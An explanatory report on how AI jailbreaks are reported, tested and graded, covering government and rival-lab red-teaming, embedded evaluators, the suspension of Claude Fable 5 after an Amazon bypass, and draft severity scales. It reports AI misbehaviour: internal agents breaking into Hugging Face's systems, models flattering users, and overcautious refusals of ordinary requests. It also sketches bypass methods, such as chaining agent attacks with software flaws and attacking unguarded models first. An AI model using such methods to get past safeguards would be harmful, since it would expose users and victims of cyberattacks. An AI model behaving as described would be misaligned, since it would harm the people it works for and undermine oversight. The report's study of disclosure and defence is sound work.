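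The same committee approved an earlier version in September 2024, and Obernolte, one of its sponsors, promised to fight for time on the House floor, as Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) reported. Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no action after the committee's vote. The 2026 bill will lapse too unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes as eager to act on technology. That might help Ross, but the lack of opposition in committee suggests that the bill's main obstacle has been a shortage of time and attention.

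### Too many reports, too many recipients

A shared reporting tool needs someone to sort the reports before they reach the vendors, because a tool that makes it easy to send a good report to eight vendors also makes it easy to send a bad one. As an invented example, suppose that people submit 1,000 reports a month, each goes to eight vendors, and each takes 15 minutes to read. The vendors would need 2,000 hours a month to read them all. If a coordinator read the reports first and passed on the best 50, the reading would take the coordinator 250 hours and the vendors 100.

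FLARE-AI does little of this sorting. It accepts every kind of flaw and requires only six fields, because a longer form would discourage honest reporters as well as careless ones. The standard format may help recipients recognise duplicates and sort reports automatically. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the delivery system if it lacked proper access controls. The clearinghouse would check identities, which would deter both spam and testers who need to stay anonymous. A coordinator could accept anonymous reports and still insist on enough detail to reproduce the flaw. But someone would have to pay staff to do this, and CERT/CC already has too few.

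Sharing also means more people know about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Any of them could leak it, and an employee of one vendor could try the jailbreak on a competitor's model. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so an attacker who broke into its server would not find a collection of working jailbreaks. But copies would still accumulate at the organisations that received them, and a national database would be an attractive target if it held details of unfixed flaws.

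A simpler risk is that FLARE-AI can suggest public incident databases as recipients alongside vendors and coordinators. If a tester sent a working jailbreak to all of them at once and a database published it promptly, the embargo would end almost immediately. The system could prevent this by sending databases only a summary until the vendors had fixed the flaw or an agreed date had passed. CERT/CC did something similar with VU#667211, as it never gave the public the prompts.

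Vendors also work at different speeds. If one fixes a flaw in a week and another needs three months, a short embargo exposes the slower vendor's customers, while a long one leaves everyone else uninformed. A fixed publication date for all vendors would at least stop one from delaying disclosure by not answering.

None of these systems can make a vendor respond. The Forum's agreement, FLARE-AI and the programme in Ross's bill are all voluntary. A coordinator can publish that a company has not replied, as CERT/CC did with six of the seven vendors it listed. That puts some pressure on vendors, but evidently not much, since OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were among the six. Whether a company made a statement is also a crude measure of whether it repaired the flaw, because it can do one without the other.

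The clearinghouse's figures on repair times would be harder to ignore if someone repeated the tests instead of relying on the vendors' own accounts. They would matter most to large customers. A government department or a bank could refuse to buy a model from a company that regularly left serious reports unanswered, giving the company a commercial reason to reply even if no law required it.

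## Testing by invitation: government institutes and rival laboratories

Independent researchers may wait weeks for a vendor to answer a flaw report, or never hear back. Invited testers seldom have this problem, because the vendor has asked for their findings and has engineers ready to act on them. These testers can often see parts of the system that are hidden from customers. In exchange, the vendor usually gets a say in when the testers publish and how much detail they include.

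The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and its British counterpart, the UK AISI, have done much of this work. CAISI, which later had a part in the suspension of Claude Fable 5, was still called the US AI Safety Institute when it reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The agreements gave it access to new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST said the institute would also work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

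### What the institutes found in 2025

The table draws on OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025.

| | OpenAI and CAISI | OpenAI and the UK AISI | Anthropic and both institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | ChatGPT Agent | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
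| Access | An early version, then the released product | Prototype safeguards, models without certain guardrails, internal policies, the reasoning of safety monitors | Prototype classifiers, models with and without safeguards, internal documents, live classifier scores |
| Flaws | Two | More than a dozen reports | Several kinds, including universal jailbreaks |
| Time to repair | One business day | Not stated | Not stated |

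ChatGPT Agent can operate a computer on a customer's behalf. The two flaws CAISI found could have let a skilled attacker take control of that computer during a session and impersonate the customer on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then got past those protections by combining the two traditional software flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself. This worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a day, far faster than the 45 or 90 days customary in software, and customers learned of the problem some weeks later.

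The UK AISI worked for longer, looking for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025. The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. Some reports led to changes in the product's software, others to stricter enforcement or retrained classifiers. OpenAI says that by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The institute could apparently still defeat the safeguards, but an ordinary attacker who tried the same thing would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

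The government testers found a way past Anthropic's early classifiers, and the company patched it. They also developed a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards against the whole class of attack. An automated system later produced another universal jailbreak by repeatedly improving a weaker one, and Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to strengthen its defences at the time of publication. The testers found some of these flaws after Anthropic had released the classifiers. Because Anthropic gave no dates, customers cannot tell how long they relied on safeguards that somebody had already beaten.

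The institutes added almost nothing to these accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) followed on 25 September. Both notices refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings, so the public learned what government testers had found only from the companies that sell the products. The institutes could presumably have objected to a false statement, but couldn't be expected to correct every omission.

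Even careful readers could misread OpenAI's account. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the ChatGPT Agent flaws could not be exploited, but OpenAI had attributed that view to CAISI. A short technical report from CAISI would have made clear whose view it was.

### Why deeper access finds more

An ordinary attacker sees only whether the system answered or refused. Anthropic showed the government testers its classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a change to a failed attack had brought it closer to success. Both companies also supplied models without some or all of their safeguards. A tester can develop an attack on such a model and then add the defences one at a time. Testers can also use the unprotected model to see how good a harmful answer could be, which makes it easier to judge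 whether a jailbreak's output is dangerous or only sounds that way.

Testing defences separately can save a lot of work. Suppose a system has two defences that fail independently, and one type of attack gets past each of them in one attempt out of 100. Someone attacking the whole system would need 10,000 attempts on average to succeed once. A tester who can switch off either defence needs only about 100 attempts to get past each one, and can then work on combining the two successful attacks.

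OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the UK AISI's accounts. Real attackers would not have these advantages, and OpenAI says some of the same failures would have been much harder for them to discover. The number of flaws found in such a test is therefore a poor estimate of current danger. The findings are more useful as a list of flaws to fix, because a determined attacker may eventually discover them without help.

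Anthropic says that a long collaboration uncovers more complex flaws than a single evaluation, since the testers come to know the system. It was in touch with testers daily during critical phases. It considers bounties a complement to this work because they bring in many different reports from a larger pool of people.

### The price of access

Two months after these accounts appeared, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with private testing organisations in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and must submit any publication for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing". The company says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy.

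The excerpts define confidential information to include the testers' own results, the terms of the contract, and the output of any model or model version that OpenAI has not released by the time the tester wants to publish. The last item is a serious restriction, because versions without safeguards make testing much more productive and a vendor never intends to release them. A tester may therefore have to leave out the most informative experiments or get written permission to describe them.

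The terms in another excerpt are less restrictive. They end the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempt non-commercial research on publicly available versions of OpenAI's technology. Two years is a long time in AI, but participants in jailbreak bounties may have to keep quiet indefinitely.

OpenAI has approved substantial reports under its review process, including one on GPT-5 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced models. Readers can't tell from an approved report what an earlier draft contained, or whether OpenAI refused to approve other reports.

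Government testers have sometimes published more than they did in September 2025. The UK AISI has published a count of the hours that human testers spent attacking Anthropic's classifiers, which was favourable to the vendor, and results from automated attacks, which were not. Neither result reveals a working jailbreak, and the institutes could publish similar results for every system they test.

### Two competitors test each other

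Rival laboratories have the expertise to test each other's models and less reason than a contractor to be lenient. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models, and on 27 August OpenAI described the results as part of a joint evaluation.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at respecting the priority of instructions and at keeping their system prompts secret. They resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models*. The Claude models often declined to answer when they might be wrong, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and made more false statements.

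According to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, Anthropic considered o3 and o4-mini comparable to its own models but had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic also found that most of the models tended to flatter users, with o3 the exception. It had not tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released before the results came out and described as a substantial improvement.

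This exchange gave testers shallower access than the government tests did. It covered released models, so it could not have uncovered a weakness in a prototype classifier. But it gave the public more detail, because each company published criticism of the other's products and named the models. OpenAI warned against treating the results as a ranking, which is sensible because each company had designed its tests while working on its own models.

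The arrangement also depended on goodwill between competitors. In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a suspected breach of its terms of use. A rival is also unlikely to get the access that the UK AISI received, since it could copy the safeguards it was testing.

### The September 2026 pledges and what followed

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Outsiders who see only the model also cannot check a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo markets itself as an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a vendor, so it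 benefits if companies accept the argument. The argument is still good, because testing a public model cannot show how a company supervises its unreleased ones.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation but no details of how it should work.

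The negotiations that followed were harder. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication and worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

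On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR staff have company hardware and office space but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish.

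OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that they had found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

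On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

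The table compares the publication terms of four arrangements.

| Evaluator and vendor | Who controls publication |
|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | The evaluators agreed to publish only a summary. OpenAI could redact it, and they could not disclose the redactions on their own. |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these publicly. |
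| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve the publication. |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions. |

One weakness in Apollo's terms is that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, but an employee's account of a problem that left no written record might never reach the public. If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, it must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

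The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of partners but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. The criticism is justified, since real employees can do both. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

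A dispute over dismissals has made it harder to judge how freely employees will talk. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, quotes the company as saying they broke its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot settle it without the company's records. Either way, employees with something awkward to report may now hesitate.

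### How independent invited testers are

Vendors choose their testers. The Frontier Model Forum says developers among its members also decide when to involve outside assessors and how deeply. An evaluator that upsets a vendor may lose the access it needs to do its work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for their privileged access.

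Money creates a similar pressure. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors or cover the cost of using its models, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the results. This rules out the most blatant conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still want the next contract. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and pays Faculty directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group. That made Accenture a poor choice by the standard of an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, which sets out minimum conditions for evaluators, including having no other significant business with the companies they assess.

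CAISI and the UK AISI avoid this problem because they are publicly funded. But in September 2025 they published less about their findings than the companies did, which limits how useful their financial independence is to the public.

The clearest account of how a vendor can influence a report comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted confidential information, and the evaluators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, and they stood by the report. But they admitted that some of their drafting and editing decisions reflected a fear of deterring developers from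 inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

This admission is more troubling than the redactions, because an evaluator can mark a redaction, but readers can't tell when it has softened a sentence in order to be invited back. One remedy is to publish the drafts. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could then see how the review changed after Anthropic agreed to revise its report.

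Invited testers sometimes report findings that are unflattering to vendors. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked half the time, Anthropic criticised two of OpenAI's models by name, and METR and Redwood found holes in OpenAI's monitoring. However, OpenAI itself announced the flaws CAISI found, after repairing them, and presented them as evidence that the partnership worked. It could not have kept the Hugging Face break-in secret for long, because another company was the victim. It is harder to tell whether vendors disclose embarrassing findings that only they and the evaluator know about, because outsiders would not learn of any that stayed unpublished.

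Anthropic has proposed a law that would reduce the vendor's influence. Large developers would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system of ratings and assignments would prevent them from choosing a lenient one, according to The Decoder. Until such a law exists, it matters a great deal whether evaluators publish what they could not examine. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess at OpenAI. If its four-month project began when OpenAI announced it, the work should end in March 2027, and readers will then be able to compare the list with Altman's promise.

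## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the first jailbreak severity scale

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government, the UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the release, the government restricted the model because of a narrower bypass that Amazon researchers had reported, and Anthropic withdrew it from all customers for 19 days. The people involved disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was, and the industry had no common scale for grading it. Anthropic published a draft scale in early July.

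### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strictest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mythos could find several software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help, and that it was the first model to complete both test ranges the UK AISI uses to measure hacking ability. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have had access to the same abilities.

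On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials and shared a report on how its researchers had bypassed the safeguards, according to a press summary, Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to the White House by phone. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model.

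The directive was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying technology to foreigners. American law treats giving such technology to a foreign national as an export even within the United States, so the directive also covered many of Anthropic's domestic customers and some of its employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, and it switched both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told other AI developers to consider whether they needed controls to evaluate their users' nationality.

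The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day.

If Amazon tested the released version, Anthropic had at most three days to respond between the discovery and the directive, whereas people who find software vulnerabilities usually give vendors 45 or 90 days. Kahn found it unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic, or why it had tested Fable 5. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share information about jailbreaks, but it is also unclear whether Amazon shared its finding through the forum. Anthropic had a new classifier ready 18 days after the directive, so a 45-day embargo would probably have been long enough, although the company might have worked more slowly if its best model had still been on sale.

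### Four accounts of the bypass

The government's account is the least detailed. Anthropic wrote that the directive did not specify the national security concern, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Axios reported that officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos and that Jassy's call had alarmed them. Feedbagel summarised a version in which Amazon told officials it could reach parts of Mythos that threatened national security. That would have been a serious finding, but nobody published evidence that outsiders could use to confirm it.

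The public knows Amazon's finding mainly through Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist who later criticised the industry's NDAs. Anthropic had privately sent her the researchers' report and asked for her opinion. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers had given Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

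Moussouris did not consider this a bypass. A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker can learn from the repair, but programmers need the same help to secure their software. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse for defenders.

She was well qualified to judge the report, though she already had strong views on export controls. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose secretary issued the directive. She also spent years renegotiating an international export-control agreement that had accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure in 2013. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer but did not pay her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the choice may have made matters worse, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". If that is right, a vendor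 that consults an outside expert during a dispute must also consider how officials see the expert's politics.

Anthropic's account changed somewhat. On 12 June it described a demonstration that had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that, in one case, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. People familiar with Amazon's concerns had already told Axios that the concerns centred on such "proofs of concept". Exploit code sounds worse than what Moussouris described, but the two accounts may be compatible. One way to test a repair is to attack the software before and after it, and a script that does this also shows how to exploit the vulnerability.

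Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. Kimi K2.7 is an open model, so an American export control could not revoke anyone's access to it.

An open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, made the same argument. Kahn counted about 100 signatories on 15 June, and Axios soon reported nearly 150. Moussouris noted that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is good evidence that defenders valued these models but provides little evidence about the bypass itself.

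The table shows which of the main claims outsiders could check.

| Claim | Who made it | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass threatened national security | Amazon and officials, according to the press | No, because they could not read Amazon's report or the government's analysis |
| Fable 5 refused to review code but agreed to repair it | Moussouris | Not during the suspension, and Anthropic changed the safeguards before restoring the model |
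| Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic | Partly, because the models were available but Amazon's exact test was not |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Partly, by trying similar requests after 1 July |
| CAISI considers the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | No, unless CAISI publishes its tests |

The retest is the strongest evidence that the directive was an overreaction. Moussouris, who had read the report, agreed that other leading models would find the same bugs. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and it did not publish success rates. A model that finds a vulnerability on the first attempt is more useful to an attacker than one that needs 20 attempts, even though both can find it. The retest also covered only the vulnerabilities in the report. Officials may have feared that somebody would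 extend the technique to harder targets, and outsiders could not test whether that was possible once Anthropic had withdrawn the model.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. OpenAI, apparently alarmed by the case, decided to release its GPT-5.6 models in stages, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*.

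### A stricter classifier

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that detects the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This is an odd remedy, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the block may barely hinder an attacker.

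Anthropic said the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but did not say how many attempts it had tested. A tester would need at least 299 independent attempts, all of them blocked, to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was above 99 per cent, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Anthropic also said that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

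CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", in Anthropic's words. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic reported its view correctly, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose bypass had led to the directive. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* goes further and states that CAISI independently verified the 99 per cent figure, but Anthropic's announcement contains no such claim.

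Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The filters were already strict at launch, when Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* called them almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's and gave "What is protein?" as an example. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that independent evaluators could not measure Fable 5's abilities properly because it refused some test questions and passed others to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming test, was 100 per cent. After Fable 5 returned, Resilient Cyber's writer asked it to find recent research on jailbreaks and was also sent to Opus 4.8.

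In July Anthropic published a list of what it wants the cybersecurity classifiers to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
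| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, analysing malware, fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities | Allow |

Most of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 seems to belong in the last two rows, and only the exploit clearly belongs higher. This means Anthropic trained a classifier to block a technique that, by its own account, mostly produced work it would like to allow. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" without harming defenders. She was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the technique, but right that blocking it would harm defenders.

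The best outside evidence on the safeguards after Fable 5's return comes from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July. It tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 is unusually hard to jailbreak, but one successful defence doesn't prove it. Less than a week later, AI Frontiers mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got help with a cyberattack from GPT-5.6 Sol.

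Another tester, the well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, had already claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards by combining disguised text with fictional framing. Resilient Cyber reported the claim but treats the jailbreak as alleged. Anthropic disputed that anyone had found a serious jailbreak. On 12 June it described the jailbreaks disclosed to it as either harmless answers or minor findings, and on 30 June it put all those reported so far in its "minor" category. To decide who was right, an expert would have to see the model's answers and compare them with what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic built its severity scale around that comparison.

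### How the draft scale works

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with its Glasswing partners, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Anthropic asks four questions about a jailbreak:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available? The highest score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
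- **Breadth:** for how many kinds of attack does the same technique work? A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** once attackers know the technique, how much effort and skill with language models do they need to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can attackers obtain the technique? A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted tester keeps secret, gets 0.

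The sum of the scores determines an initial level: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The scale adds four scores, *G*, *B*, *W* and *D*, which is roughly the same as multiplying risks. If each extra point made a jailbreak *k* times as dangerous, its danger would be proportional to *k*^(*G* + *B* + *W* + *D*), which equals *k*^*G* × *k*^*B* × *k*^*W* × *k*^*D*. Multiplying makes sense because a jailbreak that is twice as useful and reaches twice as many attackers could do about four times as much harm.

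Under the formula alone, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still score points for being broad, easy to use and public. Anthropic therefore stops scoring if the capability gain is 0 and rates the finding CJS-0.

Reviewers may raise the initial level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when a jailbreak reveals an important new vulnerability in widely used software, when no repair is likely soon, or when other unfixed flaws make the jailbreak more dangerous. The ban on lowering the level prevents a vendor from arguing down an embarrassing result after the calculation, but the vendor can still choose low scores for the four questions beforehand.

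Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a harmless example of an old database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

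Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. In one example, Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find this vulnerability, first in that month and then today.

For the earlier date, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the capability gain is large. If that gain scores the full 4 points, the total is 4 plus the score for ease of weaponisation, provided that breadth and discoverability add nothing. Breadth adds nothing if the technique finds no other vulnerability, and discoverability adds nothing if a trusted tester keeps the technique secret. Reviewers could raise the resulting level, because Anthropic gives a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely deployed software as an example of when to do so.

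Today, every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0, even though the model has done the same thing in both cases. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if it is public and a beginner can use it.

| Step | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Other tools that find Log4Shell | None, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | 4 in this illustration | 0 |
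| Breadth | 0 if the technique finds nothing else | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | Depends on the effort and skill required | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 while a trusted tester keeps it secret | Not scored |
| Result | 4 points or more, and reviewers may raise the level | CJS-0 |

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

After Anthropic's draft, the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of AI companies including Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the second. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework until then, so no common standard was yet in force. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the aim is a common way to measure attempts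 to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards.

The Forum also asks four questions, but scores each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely attackers are to use it. The combined rating runs from low to critical. A jailbreak gets 3 for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated areas, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It gets 3 for deployment if a beginner can use it with little effort to automate an attack.

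The Forum gives capability gain more influence than the other scores by using it to set both a minimum and a maximum for the rating. This prevents a public, easy technique with a small benefit from outscoring a secret one that could do great damage, which can happen when the scores are simply added. The Forum also warns that a jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 can still be harmful, and says the vendor should handle it through its usual policies and security procedures.

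Neither scale has a separate score for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that can operate a company's production systems by itself. CVSS has a similar limitation. In a recent directive, the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced CVSS with a decision procedure called SSVC as the basis for federal repair deadlines. Organisations that use the new scales will probably have to make the same adjustment for their own systems.

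The same article argues against letting companies control a scale that grades their own models. It favors an independent security body such as OWASP, which is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The writer is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its adoption, but the objection is good. A vendor that helps set the threshold for a "critical" jailbreak also influences how often it will have to report one. The Forum's version spreads this influence across several vendors but does not remove it.

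### Why publishing a jailbreak raises its score

Both scales give a higher score to a jailbreak that anyone can look up. On the Forum's scale, for example, a secret technique might get 2 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 2 for deployment and 0 for discovery, a total of 5. If the tester publishes all the details, discovery rises to 3 and the total to 8, because far more people can use the technique, even though it can do no more than before.

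This is reasonable when a vendor is deciding what to repair first, but less suited to judging a tester's work or comparing two models' safeguards. Someone who reports a jailbreak privately would get a lower grade than someone who posts it on X, and might wait longer for a repair, which would give an impatient tester a reason to publish. If a vendor ignores a report until the embargo ends, the score will also rise when the tester publishes, even though the vendor caused the problem.

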